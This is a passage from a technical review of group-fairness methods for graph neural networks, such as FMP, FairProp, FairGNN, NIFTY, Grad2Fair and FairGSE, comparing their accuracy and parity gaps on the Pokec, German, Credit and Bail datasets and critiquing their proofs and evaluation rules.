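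Ye and colleagues compared FairSIN with a plain GCN. On Pokec-z, ΔSP fell from 2.3 to 1.4 points and ΔEO from 2.1 to 1.0, but accuracy fell from 69.6 to 65.7 percent. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 1.7 to 1.1 and ΔEO from 2.4 to 2.0, while accuracy fell from 69.7 to 67.1. They did not test an MLP, although MLPs reached similar accuracies in other studies of these networks.

### Balancing the average

BeMap, by Lin and colleagues, builds on their result that a node's neighbours give no information about its group when every neighbourhood has the same mix of groups. For each node, BeMap samples neighbours so that the number from each group is as equal as possible, and averages only over that sample. This requires the neighbours' group labels.

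Sampling cannot balance the neighbourhoods of most users in Pokec-z, because they have no neighbours in the other region. For the others, a balanced sample contains about five people instead of about twenty, which makes the average a noisier signal of both the label and the region.

Fair Message Passing (FMP) keeps all the neighbours and corrects the result. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, start from the observation that averaging over neighbours is one step towards minimising differences between linked nodes. They add a term for statistical parity and look for the table F of node representations that minimises

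(λ_s/2) tr(Fᵀ L̂ F) + ½ ‖F − X‖² + λ_f ‖a P‖₁

X is the output of an ordinary neural network applied to each node's features, and L̂ = I − Â. The first term is small when linked nodes have similar values, and the second is small when each node's values stay close to its own features. P = softmax(F) contains the predicted probabilities. The row vector a has the entry 1/n_A for each member of group A and −1/n_B for each member of group B, so aP is the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each class.

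FMP minimises this approximately with a few rounds of five steps:

1. Average over neighbours and mix in the node's own features: G = γX + (1 − γ)ÂF, with γ = 1/(1 + λ_s).
2. Shift each node's values in G using the current correction u, which has one number per class.
3. Measure the remaining gap aP and add it to u, multiplied by β = 1/(2γ).
4. Limit each number in u to the range from −λ_f to λ_f.
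5. Go back to G and shift it again using the new u.

The shift subtracts γ a_i P_ij (u_j − Σ_m P_im u_m) from node i's value for class j. If the model assigns class 1 to group A too often, the shift lowers the value for class 1 in group A and raises it in group B. The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy. FMP requires every node's group, even at prediction time.

The shifts are tiny in large graphs because a_i is one over the size of the group. Suppose the groups' average probabilities differ by 5 percentage points, u starts at zero, and a user has a predicted probability of one half. One round then moves that user's values by 0.0125 divided by the group size. For the smaller region in Pokec-z, with about 24,000 users, the shift is about 0.0000005. Raising λ_f does not make the shifts larger, because it only limits u. Unless the program rescales these quantities, FMP on Pokec gives almost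 the same result as its first step alone.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report the smallest gaps for FMP. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO, in that order.

| Network | MLP | GCN | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.5 / 1.6 / 2.2 | 71.8 / 3.3 / 2.4 | 70.5 / 0.8 / 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 72.5 / 1.5 / 3.4 | 73.1 / 3.5 / 5.2 | 72.2 / 0.7 / 1.5 |
| NBA | 65.6 / 22.4 / 18.0 | 61.9 / 23.7 / 17.5 | 73.3 / 18.9 / 13.3 |

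On both Pokec samples, FMP is about as accurate as the MLP and has about half its ΔSP, although the MLP's ΔSP varies by about one point between runs. Later comparisons are less favourable. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, FMP had a larger ΔSP than a GCN on Pokec-n (2.8 against 1.6) and about the same on German, but a much smaller one on Income. On Bail, Kariotakis and Konar measured a ΔSP of 19.1 points for FMP and 18.4 for APPNP, which uses only the averaging step. This would be consistent with FMP's correction being too weak.

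Kariotakis and Konar published FairProp in October 2026. It uses the first two terms of FMP's objective, but replaces the parity term with a strict condition that the groups' average representations must be equal. This makes the problem convex, so that it has a single best solution, and they prove that repeated updates converge to it. Each layer has two steps:

1. Average as in APPNP: H ← (1 − γ)ÂH + γH₀, where H₀ is the output of an MLP.
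2. Shift every node by the difference between the overall average and its own group's average.

The shift moves small groups further than large ones, because the overall average lies closer to the large group's average. A single correction after the last layer would ignore the graph. Kariotakis and Konar show in a simple case that the smaller group would then bear almost all the loss in usefulness. Correcting after every averaging step lets the graph smooth the change.

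Equal averages do not guarantee equal rates of positive predictions. In the six-node leakage example, the values after one averaging step were 0.29, 0.29 and 0 in group A, and 0, −0.29 and −0.29 in group B. Shifting both group averages to zero gives 0.10, 0.10 and −0.19 in group A, and 0.19, −0.10 and −0.10 in group B. If a classifier predicts label 1 for every positive number, the shift reduces ΔSP from 67 points to 33. FairProp therefore has an optional penalty on the spread within each group, although Kariotakis and Konar found the shift alone sufficient for node classification.

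| Dataset | APPNP accuracy | FairProp accuracy | APPNP ΔSP | FairProp ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

FairProp removes most of the gap while lowering accuracy by at most 0.4 points relative to APPNP. This is the best trade-off among the methods here, but the main comparison leaves out GCN, MLP and ΔEO. The missing MLP matters on Bail, where Qian and colleagues trained one that reached 88.1 percent accuracy, far higher than FairProp's, with a smaller gap. Like FMP, FairProp needs everyone's group membership to make predictions.

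### Training against the sensitive attribute

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang introduced with the Pokec samples, has three parts. A GCN classifier predicts the label. An estimator, also a GCN, learns from the people whose sensitive attribute is known and predicts the attribute ŝ of everyone else. An adversary is trained to predict ŝ from the classifier's node representations.

Training alternates between the opponents. The adversary minimises its own error, and the classifier minimises

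classification loss + α | Cov(ŝ, p̂) | − β × adversary's error

The classifier's objective therefore improves when the adversary fails, so training favours representations that hide the attribute. The middle term is a parity penalty, because the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, where q is the share of people in group 1. Representations that defeat one adversary can still reveal the attribute to a stronger one.

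NIFTY, which Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik introduced in 2021, trains the model to give the same person a similar representation when the sensitive attribute changes. It copies the graph, flips the attribute in the copy, and makes small random changes to features and edges. An added loss term penalizes differences between each node's two representations. NIFTY also rescales the weight matrices to limit how strongly a small change in the input can affect the output. The method works only if the attribute is an input that it can flip. Flipping the attribute leaves hobbies, schools and most friends unchanged, so NIFTY does not directly stop the model from using them as proxies for it.

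Qian and colleagues compared both methods with an MLP and a GCN. They tuned every model over a fine grid of settings and used the same rule to choose the training epoch (a pass over the data) for each model. The cells again give accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 / 1.9 | 69.4 / 4.8 / 5.1 | 66.0 / 2.4 / 2.2 | 64.5 / 3.5 / 2.5 |
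| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 / 8.7 | 70.2 / 7.8 / 11.6 | 65.7 / 5.8 / 7.6 | 65.6 / 5.7 / 7.3 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 / 0.8 | 72.0 / 2.0 / 3.3 | 70.3 / 1.9 / 1.6 | 62.4 / 6.2 / 3.9 |
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 / 3.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 / 28.8 | 69.8 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 4.8 / 3.4 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 / 4.4 | 84.5 / 7.4 / 4.3 | 84.5 / 7.3 / 4.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 / 4.5 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 / 1.8 | 73.6 / 11.5 / 9.6 | 73.4 / 4.4 / 3.0 | 73.5 / 8.6 / 6.4 |

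On the Pokec samples, the methods mostly undo the effect of the graph. FairGNN's accuracy on Pokec-z is 3.4 points below the GCN's and less than one point above the MLP's, and its ΔSP is close to the MLP's. On Pokec-n, both methods are less accurate than the MLP, but their gaps are about one point smaller. On Bail, the MLP is more accurate than both and has a much smaller ΔSP. Someone willing to accept FairGNN's accuracy on these three datasets could use an MLP instead, which needs no link data.

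FairGNN's apparent success on the German dataset probably comes from giving nearly every client the same label in most runs. Its accuracy was 69.8 percent and its F1 score was 82.1. About 70 percent of the clients are good credit risks, so labeling them all good risks would give 70 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 82.4.

### When the sensitive attribute is missing

Organisations are often not allowed to collect the attribute they need to protect. Zhu and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of data on racial origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. FairGNN reduces the problem because it needs the attribute for only some people and estimates it for the rest. Its estimator works best in networks with high sensitive homophily, so the leakage that causes the disparity also helps to correct it.

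Other methods start from predicted attributes too. Zhu and colleagues list Fairwos, fairGNN-WOD and Themis, all of which predict people's groups and then enforce fairness between the predicted groups. They object that wrong predictions can make this ineffective or even harmful. The size of the problem depends on the kind of error. Suppose two groups are equally large and a share r of people in each group receive the correct group label. If the errors have nothing to do with the model's predictions, then

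gap between predicted groups = (2r − 1) × true gap

At r = 0.85, a remaining gap of 2 points between the predicted groups means a true gap of 2.9 points, so the correction still works reasonably well. It can fail when errors in the group labels are related to the GCN's predictions. For example, people whose friends mostly live in the other region may receive the wrong group label, and a GCN tends to give them that region's typical label. Equal rates between the predicted groups can then hide a real gap.

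FairGKD trains a "teacher" model on partial data, such as the features without the links, and then trains a "student" GNN to imitate it. This avoids predicting attributes. Training on partial data can reduce bias, but Zhu and colleagues criticise the approach because any gain in group fairness is only a by-product.

Their own method, Grad2Fair (July 2026), relies on their finding that a biased model's errors can differ between groups. It has two stages:

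1. After a few ordinary passes, train a GNN only on the training nodes that it classifies most confidently, for example the top quarter. This deliberately strengthens the model's bias towards the common patterns.
2. For each training node that this model misclassifies, measure how strongly the loss responds to changes in the node's features. Rescale this number to k, between 0 and 1, give the node a weight of 1 + λk, and train a new GNN from scratch with these weights. All other nodes have weight 1.

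Nodes that contradict the common pattern should receive the largest weights. If most northerners have label 1, for example, a northerner with label 0 counts for more in the second stage. Zhu and colleagues report that Grad2Fair beats the competing methods in most of their tests and adds little computing time.

Grad2Fair also comes with a proof that its second stage reduces the difference in loss between typical and atypical nodes. But the proof assumes that the atypical nodes already have the larger weights and dominate the training updates, so it assumes most of its conclusion. A node can also be hard to classify because its label is wrong or its features are noisy. The original model's errors on Pokec-z looked the same in both regions, which is why the method needs its first stage. Grad2Fair also cannot target a particular attribute, and checking whether it has reduced a gap between women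 and men still requires knowing the gender of a sample of people.

### Small gaps from useless predictions

When Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY on German, its ΔSP depended heavily on the rule for choosing the final epoch. The table also gives the other scores from that test. The last column is calculated here from their accuracy and F1 scores, which exactly fit a test set of 250 clients.

| Rule for choosing the epoch | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | Bad risks correctly identified |
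|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps above minimum accuracy and ROC AUC | 69.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 16 |
| Highest validation ROC AUC | 61.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 49 |

About 75 of the 250 clients are probably bad risks. The rule that gives the smallest gaps selects a version of the model that recognises only five of the bad risks and classifies about 95 percent of clients as good risks. The NIFTY paper used the loss rule for NIFTY and the ROC AUC rule for FairGNN, which could have caused part of the difference it reported.

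Qian and colleagues recommend using their rule for all methods. It picks the epoch with the smallest gaps between groups from those close to the best validation accuracy, ROC AUC and F1 score. This makes comparisons consistent but does not exclude useless models. On the German credit dataset, a model that predicts "good risk" for everyone passes the accuracy and F1 limits. It can also pass the ROC AUC limit, because ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, not on the classification threshold.

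A model that gives everyone the positive label has no gaps between groups, but its false positive rate, the share of true negatives that it labels positive, is 100 percent. Ye and colleagues measured this rate on the Credit dataset, where 78 percent of card holders have the positive label. EDITS and DAB-GNN reduce the distance between the groups' feature or representation distributions, and FairGP is a graph transformer that processes the network in parts.

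| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.7 | 46.0 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 42.7 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 78.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The three models with a ΔSP below 2 points label most of the true negatives as positive. FairSIN labels nearly every customer positive, and its accuracy equals the share of positive labels. Ye and colleagues write that it treats nearly all customers as defaulters, but since 78 percent of the labels are positive, "positive" more likely means that a customer pays. FairSIN's ROC AUC was still 72.0, so it ranks customers reasonably well and only its cut-off is useless.

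FairGSE, their own method, learns a weight for every existing edge. The weights maximise the structural entropy

H = − Σ_g (V_g/V) Σ_i (d_i/V_g) log₂(d_i/V_g) − Σ_g (C_g/V) log₂(V_g/V), with i running over the nodes in group g

Here d_i is the total weight of node i's edges, V_g is the sum of these totals in group g, V is the sum over all nodes, and C_g is the weight of the edges that leave group g. The first part grows when the members of a group have similar totals, and the second when more weight lies on edges between groups. A further loss term keeps the representations from the new graph close to those from the original graph, which itself moves slowly towards the new weights. (The printed total loss gives the entropy term the wrong sign.)

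Ye and colleagues also prove that ΔSP and ΔEO are at most √(2(H_max − H)), but this bound is uninformative for groups of similar size. H is at most log₂ n for n nodes, while their H_max for two equal groups is log₂ n + 1. The bound is therefore at least 1.41, although a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. Maximising H is also a questionable aim, because H is largest when every edge joins different groups. A person's group can then be inferred from their neighbours as easily as when every edge stays within a group.

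The measurements support FairGSE better than the theory does. On Credit, it cut the GCN's ΔSP by about two thirds, to near the label gap of 5.6 points, without adding false positives. On Pokec-n, its accuracy was 71.1 percent, its ΔSP 0.9 and its ΔEO 1.4, compared with 69.7, 1.7 and 2.4 for the GCN. On Pokec-z, the figures were 70.3, 1.0 and 1.4, compared with 69.6, 2.3 and 2.1. Training requires knowing every node's group, and the comparison doesn't include an MLP. Checking the false positive rate also doesn't catch every useless model, since a model that gives everyone the negative label has no false positives and no gaps.

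### Which methods hold up

The 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues compares ten methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. They ran each model three times and chose the settings with the lowest validation loss. Five of the datasets are standard, and they built the other two from networks of co-authors, AMiner-S with 39,424 researchers and AMiner-L with 129,726. In both networks, the task is to predict a researcher's field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of their institution. The table gives ROC AUC and ΔSP for the GCN and four of the methods. FairVGNN, by Wang and colleagues, learns to hide the features that reveal the sensitive attribute after averaging. FairWalk changes DeepWalk's random walks so that they visit the groups more evenly, and uses no node features.

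| Dataset | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairVGNN | FairWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 64.2 / 10.4 | 69.5 / 2.1 | 62.6 / 2.5 | 71.2 / 6.3 | 64.9 / 0.6 |
| Pokec-n | 67.1 / 14.7 | 68.5 / 8.1 | 66.8 / 2.4 | 70.1 / 5.3 | 61.5 / 0.3 |
| German | 67.4 / 32.4 | 52.9 / 14.2 | 62.9 / 0.3 | 65.5 / 3.1 | 54.1 / 3.4 |
| Credit | 62.6 / 20.6 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 61.9 / 12.5 | 68.8 / 9.9 | 55.5 / 6.2 |
| Bail | 84.6 / 8.5 | 92.9 / 7.5 | 85.6 / 7.9 | 84.7 / 6.5 | 72.1 / 4.7 |
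| AMiner-S | 82.0 / 7.3 | 86.2 / 5.4 | 79.3 / 3.3 | out of memory | 65.4 / 3.1 |
| AMiner-L | 86.8 / 6.8 | out of memory | 86.6 / 5.9 | out of memory | 88.7 / 4.3 |

All four methods had smaller ΔSP and ΔEO than the GCN on every dataset they could process. NIFTY was the only GCN-based method for group fairness that ran on all seven datasets. Its accuracy was within one point of the GCN's on four datasets, almost three points lower on Pokec-z and German, and 11 points lower on Credit. FairVGNN kept the most predictive power, with a higher ROC AUC than the GCN on four of five datasets and accuracy at most one point lower. However, Ye and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 90.7 percent for FairVGNN on Credit, so its small ΔSP and ΔEO there need the same caution as FairSIN's.

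FairWalk and CrossWalk, a similar method, had the smallest gaps overall. Dong and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of biased features, and recommend the two methods when fairness matters more than accuracy. But on German and Credit, FairWalk and FairGNN do little better than guessing as measured by ROC AUC, so a small gap on those datasets is of little use.

Improving fairness also takes computing time and memory. EDITS, which optimises the whole set of edges, was among the slowest methods and ran out of memory on both Pokec samples and both AMiner networks.

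Three of the ten methods are designed for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions, without regard to groups. This can widen the gaps between groups. On Pokec-n, REDRESS raised ΔSP from 14.3 to 23.8 points, while InFoRM lowered it to 6.6. On German, all three methods raised ΔSP.

The benchmark does not include an MLP, and its GCN has unusually large gaps on the Pokec samples, which leaves the methods more room to reduce them. Other comparisons from 2024 to 2026 report different results for the same methods. The table shows accuracy and ΔSP on Pokec-n.

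| Study | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 68.1 / 14.7 | 66.8 / 8.1 | 68.3 / 2.4 |
| Qian and colleagues | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | 69.7 / 1.7 | 69.8 / 2.5 | not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | 84.9 / 1.6 | 85.2 / 1.7 | 81.4 / 2.3 |

Lu and colleagues probably merged the working fields into two classes differently, which would explain their higher accuracies. Both methods reduced the GCN's gap when it was large, but neither did when it was already below 2 points, and NIFTY also lost accuracy in those cases. The label gap in the smaller version of this dataset is about 3 points, so the GCN probably did not exaggerate the difference between the regions in the last two studies, which left little for a debiasing method to correct.
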